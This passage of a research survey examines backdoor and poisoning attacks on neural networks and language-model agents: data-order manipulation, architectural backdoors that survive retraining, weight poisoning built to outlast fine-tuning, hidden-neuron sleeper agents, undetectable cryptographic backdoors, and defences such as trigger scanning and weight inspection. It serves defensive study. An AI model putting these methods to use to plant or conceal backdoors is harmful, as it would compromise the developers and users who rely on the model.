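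Swapping the batches replaces the last term with $\eta^2H_1g_2$. For example, if the one-weight model that estimates a mean starts at 0 with a learning rate of 0.1, it ends at −0.01 after training on 1 and then −1, and at 0.01 in the opposite order. The difference is small because it is proportional to $\eta^2$, but the number of pairs of batches grows with the square of the number of steps, so these differences can add up over a long run.

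Shumailov and colleagues tested several ways of exploiting this. Their attacker trains a substitute model on the batches it intercepts, ranks examples by that model's loss, and feeds them to the victim model in a harmful order. Reordering whole batches lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.5% to between 78% and 80%. In those runs the attacker kept replaying data collected in the first epoch, and the network fitted it almost perfectly, so overfitting may explain much of the drop. When the attacker resampled the data every epoch, reordering whole batches lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

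Regrouping examples into different batches did far more damage. Sorting examples by loss produces batches that no longer resemble the whole dataset, and accuracy fell nearly to the level of guessing. Judged by accuracy, controlling the order is more damaging than poisoning fixed data, since the best fixed poison in Engstrom and colleagues' tests left a network at 78%. But an attacker who controls the order has to interfere throughout training, and no experiment has compared the two attackers with the same opportunities.

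For planting backdoors, order is weaker than data. To imitate each poisoned batch with clean examples, Shumailov and colleagues chose the best of 300 random candidates, which often gives only a rough match. The imitation also requires repeating some examples and leaving out others, so the attacker controls slightly more than the order. The table gives attack success rates for a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10:

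| Training data | Trigger | Batches of 32 | Batches of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, random order | None planted | 10.9% | 10.0% |
| Poisoned | Pattern added to the images | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Clean, attacker sees the model | Flag-like pattern | 91.0% | 69.5% |
| Clean, attacker uses a substitute | Flag-like pattern | 56.3% | 68.1% |
| Clean, attacker sees the model | White lines | 33.9% | 21.8% |
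| Clean, attacker uses a substitute | White lines | 17.6% | 16.2% |

Results for the flag-like pattern varied across target classes with a standard deviation of 13 to 21 points, so the increase from 56.3% to 68.1% may not be meaningful. The gap between the two patterns is clearer. Both cover 30% of the image, but the white lines barely worked when the attacker couldn't see the model.

The attacker gains concealment, because someone who inspects the dataset finds only genuine images with correct labels. Certificates against poisoned data don't help either. Levine and Feizi's guarantee, for instance, assumes that the defender sorts the examples and fixes the random seed. But the victim still has a clean dataset and can remove the backdoor by retraining on it in a truly random order.

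### Backdoors in the architecture

Poisoned data can change the weights $\theta$ in the model $f(x,\theta)$, but not the function $f$. An attacker who changes the architecture changes $f$ itself. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues added a path with no trainable weights from the input image to a late layer. When a small checkerboard appears in the image, the path adds very large values to that layer and overwhelms the normal signal. Without the checkerboard, the path adds almost nothing, so training puts little pressure on the weights to counteract it.

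The comparison of this attack with poisoned data and hand-edited weights used the same type of network for all three. The accuracy figures are for CIFAR-10. The fine-tuning results come from the traffic-sign test mentioned earlier, and the retraining test used photographs of celebrities.

| Attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with trigger | After clean fine-tuning | After retraining from scratch |
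|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 77.8% | – | – |
| Poisoned data | 81.2% | 10.1% | Backdoor fades slowly | No backdoor |
| Hand-edited weights | 77.0% | 19.6% | Backdoor gone after one epoch | No backdoor |
| Changed architecture | 80.2% | 10.0% | Backdoor remains | Accuracy with trigger falls to guessing |

Changing the architecture was no more effective than poisoning the data when the victim used the model as supplied. It was more effective when the victim retrained the model, because retraining replaced every weight but left the malicious path in the architecture. For the CIFAR-10 figures, the attacker trained 50 models with each method and picked the best, which a data-only attacker can't do.

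With this first design, the attacker could make the model fail but couldn't choose which wrong answer it gave, because the attacker doesn't know how the retrained weights will respond to the disturbance. In data poisoning, the attacker chooses the wrong answer by writing the label. If the path activates by accident during training, the other weights can also learn to cancel it. Bober-Irizar and colleagues also searched automatically for backdoored architectures, but the effects were small, and further training removed nearly all of them within a few epochs.

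Langford and colleagues later found a way to build arbitrary architectural backdoors, according to *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025). Servers often process several users' requests in one batch, and the paper's own attack exploits this. A changed architecture can copy information from one request to another, so that one user can read or control another user's answer. No amount of poisoned data could do this in a network that processes each request separately, because no choice of weights would let information pass between requests.

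*Exploiting the Vulnerability of Large Language Models via Defense-Aware Architectural Backdoor* (2024) compared an architectural backdoor with word-based poison, using BERT, an older language model, for text classification. At poisoning rates between 0.1% and 1% of the training set, the architectural backdoor did better on one dataset and about equally well on two others. It worked almost as well after the victim fine-tuned the model on a different dataset.

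An architectural backdoor leaves visible code, but reviewers may not recognise it. In a study from *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026), 14 participants compared clean and backdoored versions of two models that process images and text. Before hearing about any attack, 8 preferred the backdoored code for one model and 10 for the other. After a warning, one participant found the backdoor in the first model and nobody found it in the second.

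### Weights prepared for fine-tuning

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, prepare a model's weights for the victim's fine-tuning by reducing the conflict between clean and backdoor gradients, which Zhan and colleagues later used to explain why backdoors fade. They minimise

$$L_{\text{bd}}(\theta)+\lambda\max\big(0,\,-\langle g_{\text{bd}},g_{\text{clean}}\rangle\big),$$

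where $\lambda$ is now the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero unless the gradients conflict. It depends on the product of two gradients, so it isn't the loss of any training example, and the attacker needs control of the training procedure to use it.

They tested this on BERT, classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The attacker poisoned half the examples in a training set, trained a model on it with or without the penalty, and handed over the weights. The victim then fine-tuned the model on clean reviews for three epochs. The table gives the share of negative reviews that the model classified as positive when the trigger was added, and its accuracy on clean reviews. For a clean model, these were 4.2% and 92.9%.

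| Attacker's data | Reviews turned, plain poisoning | Clean accuracy, plain poisoning | Reviews turned, with penalty | Clean accuracy, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The victim's own dataset | 100% | 91.5% | 100% | 93.1% |
| IMDb reviews | 14.5% | 83.1% | 99.8% | 92.7% |
| Yelp reviews | 100% | 90.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Amazon reviews | 100% | 91.4% | 100% | 92.2% |

Plain poisoning survived fine-tuning perfectly in three of the four cases. In the fourth, clean accuracy also fell by almost ten points, so plain poisoning may have damaged the model in general. The penalty improved clean accuracy more consistently than it helped the poisoning survive fine-tuning. Both methods required the attacker to deliver the weights, so the experiment isolates the value of the penalty but doesn't compare published weights with poison in the victim's own training data.

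Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how editing the weights of fewer than ten neurons by hand can make a capable agent model carry out a hidden command. The technique needs no retraining, according to Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). A data-only attacker can't confine a change to ten neurons, because training adjusts weights throughout the network. But such a concentrated change may be easier to spot, and Microsoft found that frontier agents could identify the edits as anomalous.

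### Poisoned data and poisoned models in agents

*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026) discusses poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) as two ways to make coding agents run an attacker's code. A developer who adapts a public model using public data is exposed to both.

*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tests both poisoned fine-tuning data and backdoored starting models as ways to make agents leak private information when they meet a trigger. When the attacker poisoned the fine-tuning data for a tool-using agent, 40 poisoned examples in about 4,000 had no effect, 80 gave a success rate of 1%, and 100 gave 97%. When the developer instead fine-tuned a model that already had the backdoor on as many as 5,000 clean examples, the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. On a web-browsing task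 it succeeded every time, even though the developer used a clean version of the data that the attacker had originally poisoned.

The attacker who supplies the model may get this durability by using more poison, which they can do freely when training a model to give away. Boisvert and colleagues made the backdoored models by ordinary data poisoning, at rates of 50% for the tool-using agent and 25% for the web agent. Their experimental plan doesn't put the models with 2.5% or less poison through the same clean fine-tuning.

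They also planted a backdoor without directly changing the dataset or the model, by hiding instructions in the tools and web pages that a teacher model used while it generated training examples. For the student model fine-tuned on those examples, this is a data-only attack. After fine-tuning, the hidden instructions' success rate on the student rose from 17% to 100% in the tool-use task and from 41% to 92% in the web task.

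### Comparing the channels

Attacks through different channels have no natural shared unit of effort. Fendley and colleagues suggest measuring attacks on the training procedure by the number of update steps the attacker poisons, but they warn that this number may not correspond one to one with an amount of poisoned data. The formula $w/(1+w)$ converts a fixed loss term into an equivalent amount of poisoned data, but no such conversion exists for data order, architecture or edited weights. In the table, a matched comparison gives both attackers the same model, task and opportunities, apart from the channel.

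| Channel | Access needed | Gain over data alone | Does retraining from scratch on clean data remove it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data (for reference) | Ability to add or change examples | – | Yes, but lighter clean training may not | *BadNets*; *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* |
| Loss, fixed weight | Loss code | A larger budget, but the same objective | Not while the code remains | Derivation above; no experiment needed for the objective itself |
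| Loss, adaptive terms | Loss code | Evasion of detectors; use of private data | Not while the code remains | Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov: matched for the coefficients only, gain of 1.4 to 2.0 points. **No matched comparison** for evasion |
| Gradients | A place among the participants who compute updates | More reliable damage to accuracy | Yes, with honest participants | Bouaziz and colleagues: matched for knowledge and timing |
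| Data order | Software, storage or random numbers that determine the batches | Clean dataset; severe damage to accuracy; weaker backdoors | Yes, in an honest order | Shumailov and colleagues: partly matched for backdoors. **No matched comparison** for accuracy |
| Architecture | Code that defines the model | Survival of retraining; links between users' requests | Not while the architecture remains | Bober-Irizar and colleagues: closely matched for making the model fail. **No matched comparison** for agents |
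| Weights | Ability to publish or alter a model | Preparation for fine-tuning; very small edits | Yes | Kurita and colleagues: matched for the penalty only. **No matched comparison** with poison in the victim's own data |

One experiment could fill most of these gaps. Researchers would choose one open agent model, one clean dataset, one trigger and one harmful action, and allow every attack to reduce clean accuracy by the same small amount. They would plant the behaviour through each channel on at least ten random seeds and report every run, including failures. They would test data poisoning at rates from well below 1% up to 50%, because attackers who control the code or weights can already use the equivalent of such high rates.

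The adaptive loss attack needs another control. Researchers would record the attack's loss coefficients at every step, then train a second model on batches whose share of poison follows the same schedule. If the two models behaved alike, the attack's advantage would come from the amount and timing of the poison. Any remaining difference would have to come from loss terms that poisoned data can't reproduce, such as penalties on activations.

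To compare durability, researchers would choose poisoning rates and attack settings that gave every model the same initial attack success rate, say 95%. They would then put all the models through identical clean fine-tuning, supervised first and then with reinforcement learning, and test the attack throughout. This would show whether a backdoor in weights the attacker prepared outlasts an initially equally strong one from poisoned data. Separately, they would retrain each model from scratch on clean data, once with the attacker's code still in place and once without it.

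## Whether poisoned data can plant a backdoor that defenders cannot reconstruct

An attacker who controls training can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even a test that reads every weight. Poisoned data can't hide a trigger rule this way if it reveals the rule only through its labels, because anyone with enough labelled examples of triggers could then learn the rule as the model did. In practice, the main difficulty for defenders is getting those examples.

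Defending against a backdoor can mean any of five tasks:

1. Detecting it: deciding whether a model has a backdoor at all.
2. Finding a trigger: producing one input that sets off the planted behaviour.
3. Reconstructing the trigger rule: writing a program that decides whether any given input is a trigger.
4. Removing the behaviour: changing the model so that triggers no longer work.
5. Flagging triggers: recognising them as they arrive, while the model is in use.

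A defender can flag triggers without knowing the rule behind them, but this may not be enough to remove the behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations to detect when it is about to misbehave. They ranked a random harmful case above a random harmless one more than 99% of the time, even when their training examples contained no information about the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that separate triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but some of these features don't control what the model then does.

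### Backdoors that no test can detect

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a company to train a loan classifier. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any loan application approved by changing a few trivial details, such as the last digits of the amount.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can add such a backdoor to a finished model of any kind. If the customer can only query the model, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the altered model and the original disagree. Someone who has seen triggered inputs still can't make new ones. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist. The attacker can also build the backdoor to survive gradient descent, so further training may not remove it.

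For two simple types of model, the backdoor stays undetectable even if the customer has all the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. One type is random Fourier features, which fit a linear model to random wave-like functions of the input, and the other is a network with one hidden layer of random units. The attacker runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The proofs assume that certain problems are hard to solve, such as finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables.

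Both attacks require access that a data-only attacker lacks. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that poisoned data would not hide a backdoor as well, because existing statistical tests detect traces of the poisoning, but they don't prove this. They also show that a defender can sometimes disable a backdoor without detecting it, by adding random noise to each input before classification. The defender has to know roughly how much the attacker changes the inputs, and too much noise makes the classifier useless.

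Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the result to deep networks and to defenders with unlimited computing power. Their theorem has three conditions:

- The first layer is a random matrix that compresses the input and stays frozen during training.
- The later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range.

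If the first layer turns $n$ input values into $m$, the chance that a test raises an alarm differs between backdoored and honest networks by at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. With a million inputs and a thousand outputs, that is about 3 percentage points. In the paper's small demonstration on pictures of clothing, the first layer turned 784 pixels into 256 values, which gives about 57 percentage points, too large a difference for the bound to guarantee much.

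This backdoor gives its owner less control than the bank's. For any input, the owner can produce a different input that the network maps to almost the same output, but can't choose what that output is. Networks of this type without the backdoor also contain such pairs, which partly explains why inspecting the weights doesn't help defenders. Only the owner can find the pairs efficiently, if standard assumptions about lattice problems (the basis of much post-quantum cryptography) hold.

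An undetectable backdoor can still be weak. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that in the 2022 attack on random Fourier features, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial inputs than those the key provides.

### Flagging triggers when detection is impossible

Since some backdoors are undetectable, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, asked whether a defender could at least recognise a trigger on arrival. They set this up as a game over some class of functions:

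1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an ordinary function $f$ from the class.
2. A random draw from that distribution picks the trigger $x^*$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must give a different answer from $f$ on $x^*$ but may differ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to say which.

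The trigger has to be random because an attacker who chose it could start from a function with an exception at that input and "backdoor" it by removing the exception. The defender could not tell which function was the original. Real attackers choose their triggers, so the positive results cover only attack methods that would work for most triggers.

A defender with unlimited computing power can use retraining to detect inputs that trigger a backdoor. The defender draws a small sample of inputs, labels them with the suspect function, trains a new model on them and runs it on the input being checked. The defender repeats this many times and flags the input if the new models' majority output differs from the suspect function's. A small sample rarely includes an input that the backdoor changed, so most of the new models never learn the backdoor. The method resembles Deep Partition Aggregation.

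If the class has VC dimension $d$, this defender is wrong at most about $15d\varepsilon$ of the time. For $d=1{,}000$ and a backdoor that affects one input in a million ($\varepsilon=10^{-6}$), the bound is about 1.5%. No defender can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor. Large networks have a very large $d$, so for them the bound is useful only against extremely rare triggers.

With realistic computing power, defenders can flag triggers in any class that is efficiently learnable, and for some classes, such as decision trees, they can do so without learning anything. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about an input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If the inputs are uniformly random, a leaf reached after $k$ questions receives a fraction $2^{-k}$ of them, so a backdoor that affects very few inputs has to involve a deep leaf. A tree with 1,000 leaves sends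 fewer than one random input in a thousand to leaves 20 or more questions deep. The defender can flag every input that reaches these deep leaves, which takes no longer than running the tree once.

If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can protect the class of all reasonably sized circuits. Such obfuscation scrambles a program so thoroughly that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. An attacker can use it to hide an exception for one input inside a larger function. Large neural networks can imitate such circuits, so anyone who receives a model from a stranger seems to risk getting a backdoor they can't remove.

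In a data-only attack, by contrast, the victim's training procedure determines the function. Christiano and colleagues also note that a defender who had the secret used to build their function could easily find the trigger. They suggest that access to the whole training process, including the data, might likewise help a defender when a model is obscure for other reasons.

### Why installing a rule means learning it

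In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, published in October 2026, Masahiro Kaneko uses the data-only attacker's dependence on training to prove a limit. Let $V$ be the trigger rule, with $V(x)=1$ if $x$ is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker supplies a set $S$ of examples, each an input $x$ with the label $V(x)$, which determines whether the model should learn to give the planted reply or a normal one. $\mathrm{Train}$ is the victim's training procedure, and $B$ is a quick check that reads off whether a model gives the planted reply to an input. Now define

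$$h_S(x)=B\big(\mathrm{Train}(S),x\big).$$

This function trains a model on $S$, runs it on $x$ and reports whether the backdoor fired. Suppose that the attack works, so that the backdoor fails to fire on at most a share $\varepsilon_1$ of triggers and fires by mistake on at most a share $\varepsilon_0$ of other inputs. The lemma states that $h_S$ is then an efficient learner for $V$, with

$$\Pr[h_S(x)\neq V(x)]\;\le\;\varepsilon_1\Pr[V(x)=1]+\varepsilon_0\Pr[V(x)=0].$$

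The proof relies on training and checking both being efficient and depending on $V$ only through the labels in $S$. So $h_S$ uses labelled examples of $V$ to predict $V$ on new inputs, which is what a learning algorithm does. It is wrong exactly when the attack fails. For example, if half of all inputs are triggers, and the backdoor misses 8% of them and fires on 4% of the other inputs, then $h_S$ is wrong 6% of the time.

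Poisoned labels can install a rule only if an efficient algorithm can learn it, because the training that installs the rule is itself such an algorithm. A defender with as many labelled examples can therefore run the same training and recognise triggers as accurately as the backdoored model does.

A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because the defender can read any key in the prompt, and if the key is in the weights, the model learned it from the labels, so the lemma applies. The lemma also covers poisoned preference data, as long as the attacker could have computed that data efficiently from labelled examples of the rule.

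When triggers are rare, the rates of missed triggers and false alarms matter more than the total error rate. If one input in a million contains a trigger, a program that always answers "no trigger" is almost never wrong, but it misses every trigger. The defender's retrained model avoids this problem because it has the same low rate of missed triggers as the attacker's model.

Reconstruction in this sense adds little for the defender. A defender who can recognise the planted reply could skip the retraining, run the suspect model on an input in a sandbox and see whether the reply appears, because the suspect model is already a trained copy of $h_S$. The lemma's impossibility result is more informative, since it shows that an attacker cannot use labels to install a rule that nobody else could learn.

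### A learnable rule and a hard one

Kaneko tested both halves of this question on four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were sequences of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Each trigger rule multiplied every number by its own secret weight, added the results and divided the sum by 1,024. A sequence was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512.

In the learnable version, one weight was 1 and the rest were 0, so an input was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. In the hard version, all the weights were random. For example, if an input has only two numbers, with weights 700 and 300, then 5 and 9 give 6,200, which leaves a remainder of 56 and isn't a trigger. Changing the 5 to a 6 gives 6,900, which leaves a remainder of 756 and is a trigger. Knowing whether one input is a trigger therefore reveals little about similar inputs.

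The attacker fine-tuned each model to give a fixed reply to triggers. The defender fine-tuned another copy of the same base model on an equal number of labelled examples to identify whether an input was a trigger. The table gives accuracy after training with 10,000 triggers, averaged over triggers and non-triggers so that guessing scores 50%.

| Model | Learnable rule, attacker | Learnable rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, attacker on training examples | Hard rule, defender |
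|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 85% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 82% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 82% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 87% | 50% |

With the learnable rule, the attacker and defender both improved as the number of triggers grew. On Gemma, the attacker scored 62% and the defender 59% with 100 triggers, 83% and 79% with 1,000, and 94% and 93% with 10,000. With the hard rule, both scored about the same as guessing, however many triggers were used. The attacker's models had memorised most of their training labels but couldn't generalise to new inputs.

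A rule with 16 weights is far smaller than a real cryptographic one, so a specialised algorithm might still learn it even though fine-tuning couldn't in the experiment. That would favour the defender, who can use any algorithm, while a data-only attacker depends on the victim's ordinary training.

Kaneko also tried three published attacks designed to escape particular detectors. Their triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. Averaged over the four models, the attackers reached 86%, 79% and 90% respectively, and the defenders reached 84%, 80% and 88%. Once the defender had labelled examples, even these less obvious rules were about as easy to reconstruct as to install.

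### Where the proof stops

The most important premise is that the defender has representative labelled triggers. Suppose the trigger is a string of 20 random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. A few labelled triggers would reveal the string, because they would all contain it. Without any, the defender would have to search about $10^{94}$ possibilities. The lemma applies to this backdoor but doesn't help a defender who has never seen it fire. Kaneko says that reconstructing a rule from observations and obtaining the observations are separate problems, and that the proof settles only the first. He suggests red teaming and investigations after an incident as sources of triggers.

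The defender in the proof reruns the training without examining the suspect model's weights, but needs the training procedure and every prompt or setting that might contain a key. The proof excludes models that query an outside service to check whether an input is a trigger, because the rule is then stored in that service.

"Efficient" in the proof means only that the defender's work is comparable to the training that installed the backdoor. That may be a few hours of computing for a backdoor planted in fine-tuning, but if it was planted in pretraining, the defender could have to repeat the whole pretraining run, which few outside auditors could afford.

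The training inputs must also come from the same distribution as the inputs used to test the backdoor. Under the hard rule, the label of a sequence with only one nonzero number depends on a single secret weight, so a learner could work out the weights one at a time from such sequences. An attacker who trained the model on them would give it much more useful information than a defender gets from random sequences. Ordinary training might still fail to learn a working rule from the simpler sequences, but the lemma would no longer show that it must fail.

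This gap is wider when the attacker optimises the inputs against a secret, as in gradient matching or the optimised text of *Winter Soldier*. Such inputs contain information about the result the attacker wants, and a defender who later collects triggers from ordinary use wouldn't have them.

The proof doesn't cover clean-label poison, for a related reason. Its labels would be the same without the trigger, so they contain no information about the trigger rule. The model learns about the trigger only from which examples the attacker altered and how, so rerunning the training on inputs labelled "trigger" or "not a trigger" wouldn't repeat the attack. Poison that states a rule in prose, like the documents in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, also contains more information than a list of labelled examples.

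These exceptions don't show that such poison can hide a rule from defenders. According to Kaneko, every known cryptographic backdoor relies on a channel other than labels, and no known poisoning attack has used one of those channels to make its rule cryptographically hard to learn. It is still an open question whether optimised inputs or clean-label poison could do this.

### How well defenders find triggers

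Kaneko tested whether defenders could obtain labelled triggers for themselves. Each trigger consisted of one to ten strings, all of which had to be present. With correct labels, attacker and defender needed similar numbers of examples to reach 95% accuracy. Each training set was about three times the size of the next smaller one, so the test could have missed a smaller difference than that in the number of examples needed.

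Other defenders took inputs from Piccolo, an existing tool that searches a model for likely trigger words, and labeled them with the backdoored model's own replies. With one or two strings, this worked as well as using correct labels. With three to eight, it took about three times as many examples. With nine, some of these defenders couldn't reach 95% even with 10,000 examples, and with ten, most couldn't. Their training was the same as before, so the examples caused the difficulty.

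A long combination of strings is probably hard to find because getting some of them right barely changes the model's output. Some of the attacker's training examples contained several of the strings but not all of them, and they trained the model to reply normally in those cases. Once a defender has one complete trigger, it should be much easier to work out which parts matter, because the defender can delete each part in turn and rerun the model.

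*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, July 2026) is a much larger audit and gives defenders less information. It fine-tuned about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The planted behaviours were complying with harmful requests, classifying harmful requests as safe, writing negatively in general, and writing negatively about one person. The defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison.

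In a LessWrong post about the project, Hughes and colleagues argue that the defender has to know the behaviour, because ordinary models respond to many harmless "triggers", such as an instruction to answer in Spanish. This is the language-model version of the problem that natural features can look just like backdoors.

The simplest method for finding the trigger worked best. The researchers added each of about 24,000 random tokens to about 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the behaviour appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Three methods that used gradients to search for the trigger never found it and instead found jailbreaks, which are other strings that make the model misbehave.

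The ranking method looks better here than it would in practice, because the researchers included the planted trigger among the candidates. A real defender could check tokens one at a time, but a vocabulary of 50,000 has 2.5 billion possible pairs, and there are too many longer phrases to check. A high rank can also be uninformative. In one poisoned safety classifier, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of random tokens also flipped the answer. In one model trained to comply with harmful requests, the trigger ranked only 345th.

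To tell triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly the planted behaviour depends on particular weights when a token is present. Planted triggers tended to weaken this dependence more than jailbreaks did. The LessWrong post reports that a scan based on this measure recovered the trigger 42% of the time, versus 0% for the two gradient searches in the same test.

Some triggers had no exact form to recover. One set of models, trained to respond to various phrases for one US president, also responded to the names of two other presidents up to 97% of the time. This makes a trigger easier to find by chance, but the rule the models learned is broader than the one the attacker intended. When the trigger was a conversation about a certain person, there was no special token to find.

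Even where the trigger stayed hidden, the audit often found other signs of tampering. Some models had become easy to jailbreak in general, and their scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, differed by up to 10 points from those of cleanly fine-tuned models. But a defender without a clean model for comparison can't measure that difference. Hughes and colleagues also consider their own backdoors cruder than those a serious attacker would use.

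### Searching memory and reading weights

Models sometimes memorise the poisoned data they were trained on, and Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner uses this to look for backdoors. It has a model generate text, looks for recurring strings and tests whether they change the model's behaviour. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted reply and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones.

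The scanner did much worse on other kinds of backdoor. In *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), it flagged none of the 18 models whose backdoor was triggered by a certain kind of task rather than a specific string, and two of the four models that had an explicit trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner on a model whose trigger was a broad style of writing, and only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor.

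A defender who has the model from before fine-tuning can look for the trigger without running the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measured how strongly the change in the weights affects each token and compared this with the same measurement in several clean fine-tuned models. The comparison is essential because the token rankings from even two unrelated clean models have a correlation of 0.78. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger phrase.

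Two kinds of attacker defeated the method. One added a penalty to the loss that suppressed the signal that reveals the backdoor, and the other restricted training to certain layers and disguised the rest. Both had to control the training procedure, which a data-only attacker can't do. A data-only attacker could still choose a trigger made of common words, which Khilar says the method reconstructs least well. The experiments don't cover models much above a billion parameters, and related methods have become less reliable as models grow.

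Finding the trigger this way didn't show how to remove the backdoor. When Khilar restored every weight the method had examined to its original value, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time.

Pruning parts of the network without knowing the trigger gave mixed results in the *ToxScreen* models. Removing half of the attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) cut compliance with harmful requests from about 21% to 10%, and the models kept about three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. Models with backdoors that made them write negatively did so in response to 46% of triggered prompts before pruning and 61% to 81% after losing 90% of their heads, when they did no better than guessing on the knowledge test.
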